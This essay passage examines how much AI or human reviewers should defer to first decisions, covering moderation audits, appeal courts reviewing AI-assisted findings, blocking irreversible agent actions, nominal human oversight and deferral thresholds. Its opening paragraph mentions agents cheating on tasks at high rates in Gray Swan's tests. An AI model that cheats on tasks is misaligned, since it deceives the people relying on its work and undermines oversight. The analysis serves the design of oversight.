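Suppose a reviewer finds a sign of cheating that is four times as likely to appear when an agent has cheated as when it hasn't. If the agent normally cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, the chance that it cheated this time is about 3 percent. If it normally cheats in 62.8 percent, the chance is about 87 percent. Agents may cheat less in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's tests, but the gap is so large that a company that switches agents can't safely keep its old level of deference. Appeal courts apply the same standard to every trial judge, either because they have no comparable problem or because they ignore it.

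Finally, agents can take actions that no reviewer can undo. A platform can restore a post, and a football referee can put the ball back where it was, but nobody can recover a deleted database that had no backup. Such actions should be easy to block, and the block should be hard to override.

Suppose deleting the wrong database does 99 times as much harm as pausing to ask the user. By the earlier formula, the reviewer should block the deletion if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of a mistake. Anyone who wants to lift the block should have to bring the chance below 1 percent, perhaps by confirming that a backup exists. This requirement isn't entrenchment, because it protects the database rather than whichever party decided first.

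The AI Act contains a similar rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognizing faces from a distance. No one may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either person can block it. If each independently catches 80 percent of false matches, 4 percent get past both. But if each also independently rejects 10 percent of correct matches, together they reject 19 percent. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although some of the most harmful mistakes could occur there.

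### Reviewers that block too much

People may ignore or switch off a reviewer that often blocks harmless actions, in which case a strict reviewer can provide less protection than a lenient one.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A strict reviewer catches 45 of the harmful actions but blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones, so it interrupts the user 244 times, and only 18 percent of those interruptions are justified. If the user gets tired of them and approves half without reading, the system stops about 22 harmful actions. A more lenient reviewer catches 35 harmful actions and blocks 0.2 percent of the harmless ones, so it interrupts the user 55 times, and 64 percent of those interruptions are justified. If the user reads them all, the system stops all 35.

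OpenAI accepted a similar compromise in its automated code review, letting some errors through to avoid false alarms. This suits most code because developers can usually correct a mistake later. It would be a poor choice for an action that might destroy a company's records, because even a small chance of such harm could justify many false alarms.

A company can combine the two approaches by reserving the strict standard for irreversible actions. It can also make mistaken blocks less annoying by having a blocked agent first look for a safer route, as OpenAI's does. An unnecessary block then often uses some computing time without interrupting anyone. Passi and Singh likewise see the main design problem as deciding where agents must stop for inspection without overwhelming their users.

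### Human review in name only

A person who may override an AI system but never does is deferring completely, whatever the organization's written standard. Passi and Singh argue that much human oversight of agents is nominal in this sense. To intervene effectively, they say, users need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and act in time.

Better agents can make this problem worse, because people become complacent when a system is nearly always right. If an agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions, a person who reviews 50 actions a day will see a mistake about once a month. Htin describes a 2021 Sriwijaya Air flight whose pilots failed to monitor their engine instruments for several minutes while an automatic throttle malfunctioned. They noticed too late to prevent a fatal crash.

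At Zalando, a pricing manager has to approve a category manager's price changes before they take effect. Huelden and colleagues explain that pricing managers accept or reject these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount suits the country's business targets. This may be a sensible way to control spending, but the pricing manager's approval is no evidence that any particular price is right.

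Laws can encourage companies to add human reviewers who provide no real oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone, so a company might try to avoid it by adding an employee who approves everything. Htin objects that laws such as the AI Act require a human to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. The person can then become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. Social workers face blame for overriding an algorithm if someone comes to harm and for following it if it discriminates.

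Passi and Singh report fieldwork from a laboratory team whose job is to examine agents closely, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often it fails elsewhere. They advise giving reviewers enough time, training and authority, and making the companies that build and deploy agents share the responsibility. Reviewers can't give that much attention to every action, so they would have to review fewer decisions more thoroughly.

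Htin also suggests slowing people down, for instance by having judges record their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score. This should reduce anchoring, but the judges might still combine their own view badly with the machine's output, as the radiologists did.

### De novo review of AI-assisted findings

If trial judges use AI to weigh evidence, appeal courts may have less reason to defer to their findings. In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel asks, "Why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He considers whether appeal courts should review such decisions de novo on every issue, including the facts, the admission of evidence and the amount of damages.

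Schlegel argues that a human judge can explain how they weighed the evidence, but nobody can see how an AI system weighed it. Appeal judges usually can't examine the system's training data for bias either. The traditional reasons for deferring, such as the trial judge's ability to assess witnesses, may not apply to the AI's contribution. Schlegel acknowledges that de novo review would give appeal courts more work and could delay cases, and he wants the standard to adapt if AI systems become easier to explain.

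His argument is strongest when the AI did the judging. If a model reads 500 exhibits and the trial judge adopts its conclusion without checking, the judge's experience plays no part in the finding, and the appeal judges can read the same exhibits. Current law might still protect the finding, as it protects findings that a judge copies from a lawyer's draft.

The argument from opacity is weaker. Appeal judges can't look inside a trial judge's mind, and a written opinion may leave out what persuaded its author. Researchers can at least test a model on cases with known answers, and can test it separately for different groups of people to detect bias. If a system calculates lost earnings correctly 99 percent of the time, its figure is good evidence even if nobody fully understands how it works.

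De novo review of the whole decision would also discard evidence that had nothing to do with AI. For example, a judge might use a model to arrange events into a timeline, then decide which witness to believe after hearing them both, which the appeal judges haven't done.

The rule could also have bad side effects. Judges who would lose deference by admitting they used AI would have a reason to hide it, and losing parties would have a reason to accuse them of using it. Appeal judges with more findings to review might turn to AI themselves. If they used the same model as the trial judge, their fresh review would be less independent than it seemed.

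A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. Trial judges would disclose which findings relied on AI and how they checked them. Appeal courts would review a finding de novo if the judge adopted the AI's conclusion without checking it, and apply the usual standard to everything else. Judges who checked the AI's conclusions would then lose nothing by disclosing that they had used it.

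## Setting a level of deference and checking that it works

An organization that knows why its reviewer should defer still has to decide how much. The overturn rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show how often first decision makers are wrong or how good the reviewer is.

Suppose users appeal 1,000 removals, of which 300 are wrong. A reviewer that reverses those 300 and nothing else has an overturn rate of 30 percent. A reviewer that reverses 300 cases at random has the same overturn rate, but it corrects only about 90 mistakes and wrongly reverses about 210 correct removals.

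As in courts and sports, the rate also depends on who appeals. It could fall simply because a platform made appealing easier and more users with weak cases appealed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Checking a reviewer properly requires knowing which decisions were right, but a decision can make that impossible to find out. A judge who releases a defendant before trial can see whether the defendant returns to court, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because an earlier decision determines which outcomes they can see.

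*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm, using records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The records showed when judges had released someone who then failed to appear in court, but they could not show the opposite mistake, jailing someone who would have returned. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

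The researchers got around part of the problem by comparing judges. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people a lenient judge had released, whose outcomes they knew, and ask whom a stricter judge should have jailed next. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more.

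Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people. That result is less secure because the researchers had to assume that people whom judges had jailed would, if released, behave like released defendants with similar records. The judges may have seen something that wasn't in the records, but the researchers found that even fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden information gave similar results.

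Hidden information generally limits what anyone can learn from past decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results when the decision maker knew things that the algorithm didn't. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision was unrelated to how each would have turned out. Doctors call a related problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only patients who look ill receive the definitive test, accuracy figures based on tested patients may be wrong for everyone else.

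A standard of review can also create selective labels. Suppose a bank's reviewer reverses a loan refusal only when it is 90 percent sure that the applicant would repay. The bank sees whether those applicants repay, but not whether the applicants it still refuses would have, so it can't tell whether 80 percent would have been a better threshold. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the system it would replace.

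The bank could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold. It could also randomly assign cases to reviewers with different thresholds and compare the results, much as Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges. Both methods involve deliberately making some mistakes. That is acceptable for a bank making small loans, but hard for a court to justify when deciding whether to release someone dangerous.

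### An audit of the moderation case

The company in the moderation case can avoid most of this trouble, because whether a post broke the rule doesn't depend on what happens later. A panel of experts can read any post and decide if it broke the rule, even if the post has been taken down.

Suppose the automated reviewer judges 10,000 cases without seeing the moderators' decisions and disagrees with 600 of those decisions. It is confident in half of these disputes and doubtful in the other half. The company picks 50 disputes at random from each half and gives them to the panel without saying which answer came from whom. The panel sides with the reviewer in 42 of the 50 confident disputes and 18 of the 50 doubtful ones, or 60 of the 100 overall.

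The panel also checks 200 of the 9,400 decisions on which the moderator and the reviewer agreed and finds four mistakes. At that rate, about 188 of the 9,400 are wrong. The company can now estimate the effect of each rule.

| Rule | Decisions reversed | Errors left in the 600 disputes | Errors left in all 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse none | 0 | 360 | 548 |
| Reverse all | 600 | 240 | 428 |
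| Reverse only when confident | 300 | 156 | 344 |

The company should reverse a decision only when the reviewer is confident. The reviewer is right in 60 percent of all disputes but in only 36 percent of the doubtful ones. Reversing the doubtful ones would correct 108 mistakes and create 192.

The share of all decisions reversed is 0, 6 or 3 percent depending on the rule, although the moderators are wrong 5.5 percent of the time under every rule. The correction rate can also mislead if the company looks at it alone. Reversing every disputed decision corrects 66 percent of the moderators' mistakes, compared with 46 percent under the better rule, but it creates 240 new mistakes instead of 48.

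If reversals are harmful in themselves, the earlier formula still supports reversing the confident disputes, as long as that harm is less than 68 percent of the harm done by a wrong outcome.

Under any standard of review, the reviewer would miss the 188 mistakes on which it agreed with the moderator. These are more than half of the errors left under the best rule, so the company would probably gain more by using a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the moderator's than by adjusting the threshold further.

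The theorem of Peng and colleagues also no longer applies after the audit, because the company now knows how often each party is right when they disagree.

### How far to trust the audit

Fifty cases is a small sample. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, ranges calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 percent of samples.

| Group | Panel's result | 95 percent interval |
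|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right, confident disputes | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Reviewer right, doubtful disputes | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| Agreed decisions that are wrong | 2% | 0.8% to 5% |

The case for reversing the confident disputes is strong, because it would prevent a net total of about 130 to 250 errors in another 10,000 decisions of the same kind. The case for leaving the doubtful disputes alone is weaker, because the benefit could be anywhere from close to zero to 155 errors prevented. If the panel judged 200 doubtful disputes and still sided with the reviewer in 36 percent, the interval for that share would shrink to about 30 to 43 percent. The number of undetected mistakes is the least certain figure and could be anywhere from about 70 to 470.

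The company also has to weight the two groups by their real sizes. If only 150 of the 600 disputes were confident and 450 were doubtful, reversing all 600 would leave 312 errors, more than the 288 left by reversing none. The panel's overall figure of 60 percent would then be misleading, because the company sampled the same number of disputes from each group.

The panel can be wrong too. If it makes random mistakes in 10 percent of disputes, the reviewer's true accuracy would be about 92 percent in the confident group and 32 percent in the doubtful one. Random mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are, but they don't change which rule is best.

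The panel's own errors matter much more for the agreed decisions. A panel that wrongly faults one correct decision in 50 would report about four mistakes in 200 even if there were none. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), for example, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 statements that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently misclassified as true or false, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 cases. The company should therefore have a second panel examine the four supposed mistakes before it draws conclusions from them.

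The company should separately report cases where experts can only guess at the right answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this in a setting where doctors had to predict patients' chances of recovery. It uses ordinary measures of accuracy for patients whose outcome is certain, and relies on experts' judgments of what would have happened to the others.

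### Methods for setting a threshold

The audit used only two levels of confidence. Computer scientists have developed more precise methods, mostly for deciding when a model should hand a case to a person.

The oldest is the *reject option*, which C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970. It lets a classifier decline to answer at a fixed cost. If declining costs $2 and a wrong answer costs $20, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10 percent. A reviewer that lets the first decision stand when unsure works in a similar way, except that its cost of declining isn't fixed. That cost depends on how often the first decision maker is wrong in such cases, which is why the Bayesian rule given earlier includes the first decision maker's accuracy.

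Chow's rule depends on accurate confidence estimates. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* shows that a stricter threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate if and only if, at every possible threshold, the answers just below it are no more accurate, on average, than all those above it. This condition held when a system was unsure because it had little data, but failed when circumstances had changed. For example, a system with many old movie ratings can be confident about tastes that people no longer have. In a test on movie ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as random choice did.

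Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with a model of the person. The designers train the system on cases for which they know both the right answer and what the person decided, so it can learn where the person does better than it does. This takes a lot of data and assumes that the person will behave the same way in future.

Shah and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which 10 percent of chest X-rays to show to a radiologist. When both kinds of error counted equally, choosing at random raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and a simple learned deferral rule raised it by 2.9. Choosing the cases in which the classifier was closest to changing its answer raised it by 7.4 points, and estimating whether the radiologist's opinion would change the answer raised it by 8.8. The learned rule had only about 350 X-rays for each pairing of a radiologist with a finding,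 and another version did considerably better. Still, a company with a few hundred audited disputes would be wise to start with a simple threshold.

### Including the reviewer's mistakes

Many methods assume that the reviewer is always right. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a rule that doesn't. Their example is a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. An expert can review each day's prediction. The rule sends a prediction to the expert when:

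*r* × C > *h* + (1 − *s*) × M

Here *r* is the chance that the prediction is wrong and C is the penalty for that mistake. The penalty for a review is *h*, the expert's accuracy is *s*, and M is the average penalty for a mistake by the expert on such a day. Yu and colleagues set the penalty at 1 for a review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day.

Suppose the model predicts that the water is safe, with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Accepting the prediction leads to an average loss of 2 units. Sending it to a perfect expert would reduce the loss to 1 unit, so the prediction should go to review if such an expert is available. If the expert is right only 70 percent of the time, review leads to an average loss of about 2.5 units, including the loss from the expert's mistakes, so it is better to accept the prediction.

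Yu and colleagues also derive a formula for the break-even point, the accuracy a reviewer must exceed for review to improve the final decisions. The reviewer must be right more often than the model *on the cases that go to review*, which in their test meant more than 93.05 percent of the time. Without review, 92.7 percent of final decisions were right. As the formula predicts, simulated reviewers who were 90 percent accurate lowered that figure to 91.3 percent, and those who were 95 percent accurate raised it to 93.6 percent. In a dispute over a yes-or-no question, exactly one party is right, so the break-even point for the disputes in the audit is 50 percent.

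The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated and that the reviewer is equally likely to err on warm and cool days. The first assumption is difficult to meet when the costs are so unequal. With a perfect reviewer, the rule sends a "safe" prediction to review if the risk of a mistake exceeds 1 percent, and risks that small are hard to estimate from 1,195 days of data.

This may explain why Chow's rule, a simpler method, did better. Yu and colleagues estimated the risk from six groups of signals, which identified mistakes slightly better than the model's own confidence did. But their rule cost 0.567 units a day and sent 44 percent of days to review, compared with 0.416 units and 31 percent for Chow's rule. When they repeated the comparison with 13 prediction models, the more complicated estimate did better on six. The results come from one river and imaginary reviewers, so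 they support testing a complicated rule against a simple one, but not ruling it out.

### Predicting how people will respond

A threshold that works on old records may fail in use because people change how they work. Tennis and baseball officials did this when machines began reviewing their calls, and human reviewers may become more or less careful depending on which cases they receive.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a way to predict this without trying every possible policy. They measure only how often people are right when they see a given probability *x* from an AI system, which they call V(*x*). A person should decide the case if V(*x*) is higher than the AI's own accuracy at that probability, and the AI should decide it otherwise.

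The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI decides without them. It can allow for people who misjudge evidence or stop trying when the AI's confidence is high, as long as they do so the same way under every policy.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, people were right 62 percent of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer. They spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50 percent. The best policy was to let people decide when the AI's probability was between 33 and 69 percent, and to use the AI's answer otherwise.

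Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability for each statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
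| People decide everything and see one of three ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without the AI's help, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption, and the violation could be larger where people and the AI make more of the same mistakes.

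Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added almost nothing once the AI was deciding the others. For a company with human reviewers, this is another reason to consider hiding the first decision from them. The participants were also overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people decided everything, while getting them to weight the AI correctly would have added only 0.1. The radiologists described earlier had the opposite problem, so a company can't assume its own reviewers will respond like either group.

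### Sending back, escalating and blocking

Making the standard stricter or looser only changes whether the moderators' or the reviewer's answer stands. In the audit's 300 doubtful disputes, following the moderators leaves 108 errors and following the reviewer leaves 192. If neither is reliable enough, the company needs a remedy that doesn't rely only on their two answers.

*Escalation* sends a dispute to another judge. If a specialist is right in 90 percent of the doubtful disputes, sending all 300 to the specialist would leave 30 errors instead of 108, preventing 26 errors per 100 disputes. That is worthwhile if each review costs less than 26 percent of the harm done by a wrong outcome. Sending the confident disputes as well would prevent only six errors per 100, so the company should probably keep reversing those automatically. The moderators are already right in 64 percent of the doubtful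 disputes, so by the break-even rule the specialist must be right more often than that. A specialist's record on ordinary posts is poor evidence of accuracy on doubtful disputes.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a similar policy with two thresholds. The machine decides cases with very low or very high probabilities, and a person decides those in between. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best cases to send to the person are those closest to 50 percent, where the machine is most likely to be wrong. In their simulations, widening the middle band brought smaller and smaller gains. They assume that the machine is perfectly calibrated and that the person never makes a mistake, so real gains would be lower.

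*Sending a case back* makes sense when the first decision maker can supply something the reviewer lacks. If a moderator removed a post because of the user's history but didn't record that history, the reviewer can ask for it. Sending a case back also makes sense when the choice belongs to the first decision maker, who overlooked an option, such as one of two permitted penalties. It works badly when the first decision maker has nothing to add, because people and language models tend to repeat their earlier answers. The company could give the case to a different moderator instead, but that would be a form of escalation.

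*Blocking* an action until someone resolves the dispute is best when waiting does little harm and the action is hard to undo, as with the coding agent's database deletion described earlier. A lower threshold for reversal would be a poor substitute if the reviewer then had to choose a different action itself, because it may have good reason to doubt the agent's plan without having a better one.

When a decision has already taken effect, someone has to choose whether it stays in effect during the review. Suppose a specialist needs two days to review the removal of a post about tomorrow's election. Leaving the post down during that time has nearly the same effect as upholding the removal. The company should restore the post during the review if wrongly hiding it would do more expected harm than wrongly showing it, even if the specialist may remove it again.

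Changing the threshold is still the best remedy when the reviewer's confidence clearly separates good reversals from bad ones. It requires almost no effort, while every other remedy adds delay or takes someone's time.

### When either party changes

The right threshold depends on both the first decision maker and the reviewer. In the audit, 252 of the reviewer's 300 confident objections were sound and 48 were false. If the company replaced its moderators with a model that avoids nine-tenths of the mistakes the reviewer confidently catches, about 25 objections would be sound and 48 would still be false. Reversing every decision the reviewer confidently objects to would then add about 23 errors per 10,000 decisions, even though the reviewer is as good as before.

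The company should recalibrate a new reviewer's probabilities on cases with known answers, because 90 percent confidence from one model may not mean the same as 90 percent from another. If the new reviewer sees the first decision, the company should also repeat the test with opposite first decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, in their fact-checking system. The AI's own accuracy rose from 73.3 to 86.4 percent. The share of statements that people should decide fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the benefit of involving people fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

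The cut-offs of 33 and 69 percent stayed the same, because they depend on how people perform at each probability. A company that had used those cut-offs and recalibrated the new model would have adjusted automatically. One that had fixed a quota, such as sending people the 45 percent of statements the AI was least sure about, would have had people overruling the AI where it was more accurate than they were. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one, but they might check less carefully once they noticed how rarely it was wrong.

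The cases can change even if both parties stay the same. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model to ten other river stations. It was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule sent only 8 to 36 percent of days to review because the model's confidence stayed high. A separate check for unfamiliar data sent every day to review. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer and no limit on the number of reviews. Sending every case to review works as a temporary measure while the company collects enough local cases to set a new threshold.

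A company can also keep adjusting its policy as results come in. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that assigned 20 patients at a time to hospital appointments and left some of the assignments to people. An algorithm chose how many to leave, favoring numbers that had worked well but occasionally trying ones it had little data on. In an evaluation with data from 800 participants, the people and the system together did better than either alone. The participants could contribute because they had more accurate information about the patients than the system did.

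A moderation company could test several thresholds in the same way, but it would need to learn which decisions were right. It couldn't judge this by the number of successful appeals, because the algorithm would then select whichever threshold produced the most convenient overturn rate. The company would have to keep sending a random sample of both disputed and agreed decisions to the panel, and check a larger sample whenever it changed the moderators, the reviewer or the rules on what users may post.
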